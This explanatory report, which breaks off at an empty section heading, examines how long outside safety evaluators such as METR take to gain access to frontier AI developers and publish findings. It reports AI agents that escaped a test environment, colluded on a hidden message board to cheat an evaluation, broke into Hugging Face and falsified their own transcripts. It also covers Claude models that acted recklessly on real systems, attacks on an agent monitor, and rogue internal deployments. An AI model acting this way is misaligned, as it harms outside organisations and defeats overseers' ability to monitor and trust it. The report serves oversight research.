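# How long it takes to put outside safety auditors into frontier AI companies, and whether standby arrangements shorten the wait

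## Outside audits and the stages between request and finding

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. They test their own models for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, and they also let some outside organisations, called external evaluators, test the models or examine the developers' safety practices. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, measures how much work AI systems can carry out on their own. SecureBio, also a nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology, and Apollo Research studies whether models work covertly against their developers. These arrangements are largely voluntary, so developers have much influence over when evaluators get access and what they see.

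The terms evaluation, verification and audit are often used loosely, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines them more precisely. Under its definitions, evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a model or an organisation, and verification checks whether a particular claim is true. An audit is a systematic examination, by a qualified party, that gives others assurance that a company's claims are accurate or that it meets a standard. Much of what outsiders now do for AI companies is evaluation in this sense, and only some of it comes close to an audit.

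### What the evaluators do

Outside evaluators usually test a model shortly before its release. They set it tasks through an API (a programming interface to a model that stays on the developer's servers) and study the answers. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and written answers to a questionnaire about risk. A small team can do this work, but it rarely gets much time. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for five business days, reduced the scope of its assessment, and in the end got four days. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted.

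Some outside evaluators check the argument in a developer's own report on a model's risks instead of testing the model themselves. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), a small team received the unredacted draft on Claude Opus 4.6, including five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public, and asked the company more than two dozen questions. The draft arrived on 11 February and the review came out 29 days later, on 12 March. The review had some effect, as Anthropic revised its report during the process and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. But a reviewer relies on experiments that someone else ran. Anthropic told METR privately that one of its experiments had methodological problems, which slightly raised METR's expectation that other experiments had undetected problems.

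Sometimes a review is the only practical choice. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company trained its open model, gpt-oss, for harmful uses to estimate the worst that a malicious user could do with it. Few outsiders have the infrastructure to repeat this training, so the outside reviewers spent several weeks critiquing the method.

METR has also made a broader assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers the risk from AI agents at work inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. METR argues in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that repeating such an assessment periodically is more promising than examining one model at release.

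In July 2026, METR said that investigating the cause of an incident requires running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff, and searching the training data for similar episodes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, and a narrower first look less time. The inquiry into the July 2026 hack, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, was of the narrower kind. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The terms were three visits, seven agreed questions and no payment, according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026).

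Embedded evaluators place staff inside the developer for a period, with access to internal systems and employees. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, to see what it would miss. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes a larger plan for Apollo Research to place a team of six in OpenAI for four months. The deepest version is employee-level access, which gives evaluators nearly the same access to internal tools, documents and staff as the developer's own risk assessment team. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reports that the six METR researchers at Anthropic have company laptops and office space.

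### Access and assurance

Two engagements with the same name can differ greatly in what the evaluator can see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that people tend to group together as "access".

Model access has four levels, the lowest being no access before release. With black-box access, the evaluator can only put questions to the model and read its outputs. Grey-box access gives a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities behind each word, and some ability to retrain the model. With white-box access, the evaluator can see and alter the model's internal states. Model information covers the training data, the set-up in which the model will run, and the developer's internal test results and safety measures. A company can disclose each of these minimally, substantially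 or comprehensively. The evaluation timeframe is the number of days the evaluator gets.

Charnock and colleagues group these into three levels. AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information, AL2 grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 white-box access with comprehensive information. AL1 and AL2 require at least 20 business days, and AL3 requires more. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues regard AL1 as current best practice, but that seems generous with respect to time, since they also report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

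The parts of the taxonomy are poor substitutes for one another. A team with four days can't make much use of a large file of internal test results. If the team has 20 days instead, the developer may change the model in the meantime and release a version the team didn't test.

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence a reader can place in the result, using AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that run from limited to very high. The costs are their own rough estimates, and the readiness dates are forecasts from January 2026. The forecasts for the two highest levels assume large investments soon.

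| Level | Duration | Access | What it can still miss | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions; a few internal documents | Any intentional concealment; abilities that take skill to draw out | $300,000–600,000 | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; safety documents; staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
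| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access; authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access to the organisation; inspections at short notice | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

They recommend AAL-1 as the floor for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Several of them work for evaluators, so they may have an interest in calling for more evaluation, but they also know best what a three-week test misses. Apollo's four months at OpenAI look closer to AAL-2 in length. However, AAL-2 covers company practices more broadly, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* shows each of the four evaluators covering a separate part of OpenAI's safety work.

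A delay of weeks matters because what auditors examine keeps changing. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead when Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, announced version 4.3 of its Intelligence Index on 7 September 2026. Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, had passed both by the end of the month. METR also tracks a "time horizon", the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. "How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?" (May 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, put it at a little over four months for a stricter version of the measure. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows by about 17 per cent during a 20-day test and doubles during an engagement like Apollo's. These estimates are getting harder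 to interpret (for GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found that the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating), but the problem is clear without exact figures. A company can also change the filters or tools around an unchanged model, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks.

### From trigger to publication

Whatever the kind of engagement, it passes through roughly the same stages.

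1. Trigger: a planned release, a new risk report, an incident or a date in the calendar creates the need.
2. Request: somebody, usually the developer, approaches an evaluator. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.
3. Agreement on scope and publication: the two sides settle the questions, the access, the money and the right to publish. Contract excerpts that OpenAI has released require its written approval before an evaluator publishes anything.
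4. Choice of staff: the evaluator finds people with the right skills and without disqualifying ties to the company.
5. Security checks and equipment: the developer screens those people and issues accounts, laptops or desks. Charnock and colleagues point out that this uses up the time of the developer's own staff, who may have no experience of it.
6. Usable data: the developer hands over models, transcripts and documents in a form the evaluator can work with.
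7. The work itself.
8. Redaction: the developer reads the draft and asks the evaluator to remove confidential material.
9. Publication.

Some of these stages can overlap. The evaluator can pick its people, and the developer can screen them, while lawyers negotiate the contract. Redaction of early chapters can begin before the last ones are written. Other stages must happen in order. A developer is unlikely to release confidential transcripts until the evaluator has signed a nondisclosure agreement, and analysis of the transcripts can't start until they arrive.

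An invented case shows how this adds up. An incident happens on day 0.

| Step | Length | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Developer decides to call an evaluator | 3 days | 0–3 |
| Scope and publication terms | 10 days | 3–13 |
| Choice of staff, then security checks and laptops | 11 days | 3–14 |
| Preparation of usable data, once the scope is fixed | 9 days | 13–22 |
| The work | 15 days | 22–37 |
| Redaction and publication | 8 days | 37–45 |

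The deployment lag is the time from the event or decision that calls for an audit to the day qualified people start work with usable access. Here it is 22 days. The team has its laptops on day 14, but this does not end the lag because the laptops have no transcripts on them. The reporting lag, from the end of the work to publication, is 8 days. It was also 8 days for the Opus 4.6 review, which METR sent to Anthropic for publication review on 4 March.

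The critical path is the chain of steps that must happen one after another and so sets the shortest possible total time. Here it consists of the decision, the terms, the data, the work and the redaction, which together take 45 days. Staffing and security checks are not on this path and could take eight days longer without delaying publication, so cutting the checks from seven days to one would not bring publication forward.

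### Pledges, pre-commitments and standby arrangements

Companies can settle some of this in advance, but the terms for doing so are easily confused. A pledge is a public promise to admit auditors that does not yet specify who they will be, what they can access, how they will be funded or what they may publish. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI made pledges of this kind in September 2026. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports Anthropic as acknowledging that standards for access, reporting and funding were still unsettled.

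A pre-commitment is a binding agreement, made before the need arises, that fixes some or all of those things. METR's later terms at Anthropic come close to this. UA.News reports that Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications on the company's risks, incidents and practices, and may request the removal of only narrow categories of information, such as customer data. If Anthropic cannot withdraw these terms, the two sides should not need to negotiate over publication after the next incident.

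A standby arrangement is a pre-commitment that also keeps named people or organisations ready to start within a stated time.

In the invented case, a pledge might shorten the three days before the request but would not change the later steps. A pre-commitment on scope and publication removes a ten-day step, but the work starts only eight days sooner, on day 14, because staffing and security checks take until then. If a standby arrangement also supplies people who have already passed those checks, they can start on day 12, when the data is ready. Starting any earlier would require the developer to prepare its transcripts faster or decide sooner that it wants outsiders.

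## How long METR's planned assessments took

METR has worked with frontier AI developers often enough since the summer of 2025 that this section can use real dates instead of invented ones. The table lists seven pieces of work that METR and the companies planned, and leaves out inquiries that followed an incident. Most publication dates come from METR's list of updates, and the start dates of the reviews come from their appendices. The Singapore news channel CNA reported the dates of the exercise at OpenAI, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the dates of the last study.

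| Work | Staff | Start | Length of work | Published | Reporting lag | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's summer 2025 sabotage risk report | Small METR team | 20 August 2025 | 67 days | 28 October 2025 | 2 days | Unredacted report, internal documents, written answers, calls with staff |
| Review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 | Small METR team | 11 February 2026 | 21 days | 12 March 2026 | 8 days | Unredacted report, written answers |
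| Embedded exercise at Anthropic | One METR employee | 5 March 2026 at the latest | 3 weeks | 26 March 2026 | Unknown | Internal systems |
| Review of the automated R&D section of Anthropic's February risk report | Small METR team | 6 March 2026 | 52 days | 8 May 2026 | 11 days | Unpublished supplement, material from the previous review |
| Frontier Risk Report (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI) | METR team | 16 February 2026 | 4 weeks | May 2026 | About 7 to 11 weeks | Most capable internal models, unpublished information |
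| Embedded exercise at OpenAI | One researcher each from METR and Redwood Research | 21 July 2026 | 3 weeks | 22 October 2026 | 72 days | Internal code, documentation, some technical staff |
| Study of AI-driven research speed-up at Anthropic | METR team | 12 August 2026 | 11 weeks | 5 November 2026 | 7 days | Internal data, including on unreleased models; about 15 interviews |

Sabotage here means harmful action a model takes on its own that contributes to a later catastrophe. Automated R&D means AI systems taking over research, especially research on AI. The first row uses the date METR received Anthropic's last draft as the end of the work, so the two-day reporting lag is probably an underestimate. The figures for the Frontier Risk Report are partly estimates.

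### Before the official start

Nearly every row omits the deployment lag. METR dates each review from the day Anthropic handed over a draft or supporting documents, but by then somebody had already asked for the review and METR had a small team ready. The official start therefore falls near the end of the lag, and the appendices don't date the earlier steps.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a few of its staff had commented informally on earlier drafts, as individuals, before the official start on 20 August. METR started work on the speed-up study on 12 August, but Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had begun the process with METR "earlier in the year", in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The preparation may therefore have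 taken months, but McCandlish didn't say which month it began.

Anthropic's risk report is dated February 2026, and METR received the unpublished supplement on 6 March, according to its May review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). If the report came out in February, METR waited between 6 and 33 days for the supplement. This was a favourable case, because METR was already reviewing another Anthropic report at the time.

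### What took the time in the reviews

Exchanges with the company take up much of the time in a review. For the Opus 4.6 review, METR sent Anthropic a first draft after 14 days. Anthropic took six days to revise its own report in response, METR updated its review in one day, and Anthropic's publication review and the release took eight more days. The May review took longer. METR sent a list of disagreements after 19 days, a draft 20 days later and the final versions 13 days after that. Publication followed 11 days later.

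Anthropic therefore learned of METR's criticisms well before the public did. The gap was 15 days in March and, counting from the list of disagreements, more than six weeks in the spring. The company can use this time to correct mistakes, but the changes make it harder for readers to tell what the reviewers first saw. To address this, METR wrote two versions of each review, one on Anthropic's original text and one on the text as revised or as METR expected Anthropic to revise it. METR (2026) recommends that readers of the May review start with the original version.

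In the summer 2025 review, METR's follow-up questions to Anthropic took extra time but caught an error. METR gave the company an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions that it had to confirm or explain. One of them concerned training pressure on the model's chain of thought. If a developer penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out, which makes its written reasoning a poor guide to its behaviour. Anthropic first answered that this pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

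To check the employer's answers, METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic agreed and called for volunteers on Slack, but METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published, ten weeks after the official start. That employee's account contained no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist, but one interview is a very small sample. A longer engagement would not necessarily have produced more interviews, since they also depend on busy staff having time.

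Delay affected the conclusions of both 2026 reviews because it gave METR a record of public use to rely on. In March, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. In the May review, Anthropic had based its case that the model couldn't automate research mainly on a survey of 16 employees, in which the most reassuring answer available was a chance below 50 per cent. METR judged the evidence in the report inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests supported the conclusion and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

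This inference is reasonable, but it only works for a model that turns out to be safe. If Opus 4.6 had been dangerous, the evidence from those months would have been the harm it caused. The May review also did not apply to Opus 4.6's more capable successor, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic already had that model when the review came out, so readers needed an independent opinion on it too.

### The 18 weeks of the Frontier Risk Report

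For the Frontier Risk Report, METR had to do with four companies what it had previously done with one. It had the idea some time before starting. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a new line of work in which METR would assess each company periodically and combine the results into a public assessment of the whole industry. The METR researcher who wrote the Frontier Risk Report said the work took 18 weeks, spent pitching the exercise to the four companies, agreeing contracts, sending questionnaires, settling redactions and writing.

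The published dates allow a rough breakdown of those weeks. If they ended with publication in May, they began between 26 December and 25 January. The assessment window, the period that the findings describe, ran for four weeks from 16 February to 16 March. That leaves about three to seven weeks beforehand for the pitch, contracts and other preparation, the closest equivalent to a deployment lag in METR's planned work. The seven to eleven weeks after the window went on the remaining analysis, redactions and writing. Some testing may have continued after 16 March, in which case the reporting lag was shorter.

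In the pitch and the contracts, METR had to make participation acceptable to four competitors, so it let any company leave silently at any point before approving the use of its unpublished information. METR connects this offer with its need for good working relationships with the companies. The offer may well have saved weeks of negotiation, but it also meant that a company could have left after seeing unwelcome results without readers learning that it had taken part. In return, the companies had no right to approve the final report, a condition METR had lacked in earlier work.

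Each company then supplied its models, along with information on how staff used and monitored AI internally and on the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which unpublished facts METR could disclose. METR could not settle the text of the public report until all four had answered, so this stage lasted as long as the slowest company took. Meanwhile, METR could work on other chapters but could not finish the comparison across the industry. It sent all four companies a courtesy draft a week before planned publication and made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

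The companies could also remove or anonymise facts about themselves. METR mentioned a removal in the text only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions, and it says it had a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither fully defensible nor important to the assessment. These choices probably made the 18 weeks possible, since contesting every redaction with four legal departments would have taken longer and might have left METR with fewer than four companies.

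The result was at least two months old when it appeared in May. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust. METR expected this robustness to increase substantially in the coming months, so the result described February and March well but was likely to be out of date soon.

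### The two embedded exercises

Both embedded exercises involved three weeks of work by one or two people. At Anthropic, an employee initiated the collaboration, separately from the Frontier Risk Report. METR published on 26 March 2026, so the three weeks must have begun by 5 March. Without an end date for the work, the delay between finishing it and publishing is unknown.

The dates of the exercise at OpenAI are better documented. It ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026, with one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They could see internal code and documentation and speak to some of the technical staff. According to CNA, OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. These conditions address AI companies' fear that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals.

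Publication came on 22 October, 93 days after the work started. The reporting lag after the work ended took up 72 of those days, more than three-quarters of the total. OpenAI received a full 61-page internal report, but the two nonprofits had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from this summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. They expect more transparency in future.

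OpenAI may have spent part of the ten weeks on repairs. It makes sense to fix security problems before announcing them, and OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards. But the dates don't separate repairs from writing and redaction, so outsiders can't tell how much of the wait was for safety. The evaluators had also assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was still expanding it, so the public summary described a version that was at least three months old. An agreed publication deadline could have shortened that gap considerably, while sending the researchers in a week sooner would have made little difference.

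### What readers lost in the November study

The last study in the table had the deepest access and the heaviest redaction. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of any speed-up came from using AI in research, and what might hold it back. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems) quotes METR's list of what it received, which includes scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld information in a few cases. METR's team met frequently with the two Anthropic employees it believed knew the most about measuring the speed-up.

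METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Access to unreleased models raised the figure. Infobae notes that Anthropic had reported 1.7 without them.

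METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to redact any unpublished information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Zvi points out that the missing material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks, meaning shortages of computing power, data or ideas that could slow progress. Readers get only METR's opinion, which is that it saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months. METR was not confident about this, because its understanding had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

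The remaining evidence is weaker. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check and may exaggerate real progress. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, which METR regarded as very weak evidence. METR also estimated, with much uncertainty, that AI accounted for around 80 per cent of the speed-up, but readers can't easily judge whether 50 or 90 per cent would have been as reasonable. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that the redactions limited how detailed METR's estimates of the acceleration could be.

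The redaction matters more because researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the hidden evidence, and other experts might have reached a different conclusion from it. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

McCandlish accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. He says in the statement quoted by ETV Bharat that they were made because the material is commercially sensitive and because explaining what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster too. The second reason is serious, because a safety report that spread the methods behind the risk would defeat its purpose. But both reasons apply to much of the same material, so an outsider can't tell which one justified a particular cut. Zvi suggests showing Congress the full report, which would allow a further check without publishing the methods.

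METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers of the November study at least know that they are missing the best evidence. The evaluators at OpenAI had no such right. The summer 2025 review came closer to a good arrangement. Anthropic's cuts to its own report were small and marked in the text, and METR could comment on them publicly. After METR recommended summarizing one redacted passage, Anthropic added some of the information to the public version.

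The November study's seven-day reporting lag may not measure the same thing as the 72-day lag at OpenAI. METR could hardly have written 100 pages, had Anthropic redact them and published the result in one week, so some of the writing and redaction probably happened before the assessment officially ended on 29 October.

### Whether repeat engagements started faster

METR's record gives only weak evidence that a second engagement starts faster than the first. It should start faster, because the two sides know each other and have already signed agreements. But most dates before the official start are missing, and the table contains no clear first engagement with Anthropic to compare with the later ones. METR had evaluated models from Anthropic and OpenAI for years, as KSL notes.

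The May review is the best sign of a faster start. METR received the material for it on 6 March, two days after sending Anthropic the previous review to check before publication. METR again used a small team and a joint Slack channel, and it could reuse Anthropic's earlier answers and the passages that the public had not seen. Anthropic and METR apparently had little left to negotiate.

The reviews themselves did not get steadily shorter, taking 69, 29 and 63 days from official start to publication. METR took 14 days to produce its first draft in February 2026 and 39 days for the next one, even though it could reuse material.

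Anthropic's next risk report came out on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR's review of the section on misalignment followed 67 days later, and its review of the section on automated R&D 83 days later. METR's review of that section of the February report came 69 to 96 days after publication, depending on the day in February the report appeared, so the second round was not clearly faster than the first. METR found that the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Because of the wait, readers had that version for almost 12 weeks without METR's correction.

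These comparisons are crude because the reports differed in length and difficulty. METR also had other work. Between 16 February and 16 March, it was working on the Frontier Risk Report while finishing one review and starting another. In August it started the speed-up study, and two of its staff spent part of the summer investigating an incident at OpenAI. Familiarity may have saved time that METR then lost because the same people were working on several projects.

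New kinds of access also seem to need new terms, even between organizations that have worked together before. In March and May, Anthropic could veto the whole review, while none of the four companies could block the Frontier Risk Report. In the November study, Anthropic could remove almost any evidence, but METR was free to reach its own conclusions. Someone had to negotiate each of these changes, and an agreement for a document review saves little of that work when the next project needs unreleased models and staff interviews.

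A repeat of the Frontier Risk Report, which METR tentatively planned for late 2026, would be a better test. If the same companies took part on similar terms, researchers could compare the time from METR's first approach to its first usable data with the three to seven weeks the pilot took.

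## Outside investigations after the incidents of July 2026

Evaluators and developers can plan a review of a risk report months ahead, but not an investigation of an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each found that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and each then had to agree terms with METR before outsiders could investigate. The outside investigators at OpenAI published a narrow report 37 days after the company traced the attack. Anthropic agreed to a broader investigation, but arranging it alone took about that long.

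### OpenAI's 37 days

Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 AI agents from an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they coordinated through their own message board, mostly to find ways to cheat on the evaluation.

The Decoder reports that Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day, and also announced that METR would assess the models' behaviour.

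Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, who worked on it under contract to METR. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started work on its premises that evening. The timeline attached to their report shows how the time was spent.

| Dates | Stage | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 11–20 July | OpenAI discovers that its own agents are responsible | 9 |
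| 20–29 July | OpenAI, METR and Redwood agree terms | 9 |
| 29 July–15 August | Investigators work with partial data, over two visits | 17 |
| 15–26 August | Third visit with nearly complete data, then writing, OpenAI's review and publication | 11 |

The deployment lag was nine days if partial data counts as usable access, and 26 days if only the nearly complete set does.

They probably did need it. On the first visit they had about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and a partial reconstruction of the message board. OpenAI had copied the board on 20 July, but the investigators did not receive the full set of 1.2 million entries until late on 31 July, the last day of the visit. They submitted a first report the next evening, warning that they could not draw confident conclusions.

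On 3 August the investigators asked for a much broader set of data, but offered to continue without it if they could describe what was missing. OpenAI chose to continue, saying that collecting everything would take substantial additional time. During their second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators checked how complete their data was. They took a random sample of messages, of which 15 were about the attack, and could trace only three of those to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

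OpenAI then collected about 1,200 transcripts, using a simple search that the investigators could check, and supplied them on 15 August. The investigators learned from them, on their third visit, that some agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own transcripts, which an earlier search had missed. They found this in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts, though every case they saw was a small and obvious test. If OpenAI had published the first report, readers would have had it more than three weeks sooner but without this finding.

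The report came out ten days after the third visit ended, and OpenAI had the draft for only about four of those days. The public summary of the embedded exercise at OpenAI, which ended five days before the visit did, took 72 days to appear. Security repairs may have delayed that summary, so the comparison is imperfect, but OpenAI was evidently able to review a long and sensitive report within days.

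### What the OpenAI investigation left out

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. This period excluded two related problems. OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. According to Cotra's account on the blog Planned Obsolescence and the investigators' summary, OpenAI described both problems in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, about a week after the investigation began. Wijk and colleagues explain that the agreement did not cover checking the claims in that talk.

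Some evidence from the period had also been lost. On 6 July, five days before the attack, OpenAI replaced a system that agents had been misusing, which erased an earlier message board. The investigators saw only one transcript from before that date. OpenAI told them that they were missing no critical steps, but they could not verify this.

The most serious limit was that the investigators could not run the internal research model, which accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack (GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the rest). They could read what the internal model had done, but could not test whether it would do the same thing again, or something worse, under different conditions.

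### How three people examined 1,300 transcripts

The final dataset contained about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long (tokens are the fragments of text that language models process). One person reading full-time would need about six weeks to read five million tokens of ordinary English, and these transcripts were much harder to follow. Three people with six days on site therefore had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents.

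The investigators used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to run twelve searches over the full set, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or trying to warn them. These agents often managed further agents. The agents picked out passages, rated their importance and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators then read selected passages and checked what they could. They estimate that this used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied for free.

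This made the investigation possible in the time available, but it introduced errors. One agent left out a large amount of data when making a draft figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. A third described an attempt to submit malicious code to Hugging Face without making clear that the attempt was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes.

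The agents also shifted the bottleneck to human review. The investigators had little time to read the results of their searches for large joint projects and for team structures among the agents, or the final results of the search for attempts to evade security checks. Adding more agents would not have helped here, because there were too few people to judge the findings.

Using GPT-5.6 Sol also raised a problem of independence, because the model had taken part in the attack. The investigators didn't notice it lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have caught it. They could have reduced this risk by using another company's model, but that would probably have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor. An openly available model run on OpenAI's own machines might avoid both problems, but it might also be less capable.

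How fast the investigators could work also depended on OpenAI. The model's cybersecurity filters hindered their work until OpenAI provided a version without the filters. OpenAI also raised the limit on how much text the agents could process, from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. Without these changes, the three investigators would have done much less.

AI agents were most useful for checking whether the data was complete. In the final dataset, an agent located the exact action behind 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages. A person can verify such a match by comparing the message with the transcript. Judging an agent's motives is harder to delegate, because it requires much more context and the reader can't easily see what the AI analyst has left out.

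### Anthropic's longer and broader investigation

After OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were supposed to work in simulations, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet.

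The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company relied on AI agents for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. In August, before Anthropic and METR announced a signed agreement, assembling transcripts to share with METR led Anthropic to notice that the search had missed a set with internet access. That set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity.

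On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* said only that the company was "planning to work with METR". Anthropic announced the signed agreement on 9 September, 41 days after the first disclosure. Lack of contact does not explain the delay, since METR had started its study of research speed-up at Anthropic on 12 August.

Politicians were also asking for evidence. US congressman Greg Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic on 10 August and received a reply on 24 August. On 2 September he called the reply insufficient, partly because Anthropic had not released the logs he had requested. A week later, Anthropic published the transcript of its most worrying incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5. The four incidents included seven runs, so most of the record remained private.

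Anthropic's explanation changed over these six weeks. In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. By September it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they had acted recklessly. It said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

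Anthropic's first explanation was mistaken, which is a good reason to want an outside opinion but also a reason not to expect a reliable one within days. Anthropic reached its second explanation by rerunning the models from points in the original transcripts with altered evidence, and by examining the models' internal states. A quick outside review of the transcripts might have repeated the first mistake. But the second explanation also comes from the company whose models and training are in question.

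METR does not appear to have published its findings on these incidents as of early December 2026, 18 weeks after the first disclosure. The initial agreement was for eight weeks, so it would have ended on 4 November if it began on the day of the announcement. The two sides could extend it, and Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought it needed. The investigation may still be going on, or METR may have finished but not yet published.

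Other reports on Anthropic have appeared since, but they don't fill this gap. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal risk report. The November study of research speed-up is separate from the incident investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic also assessed Mythos 5's behaviour in the UK AI Security Institute's July tests and called it severe, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026), but that assessment was the company's own work.

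### METR's proposal and what the companies granted

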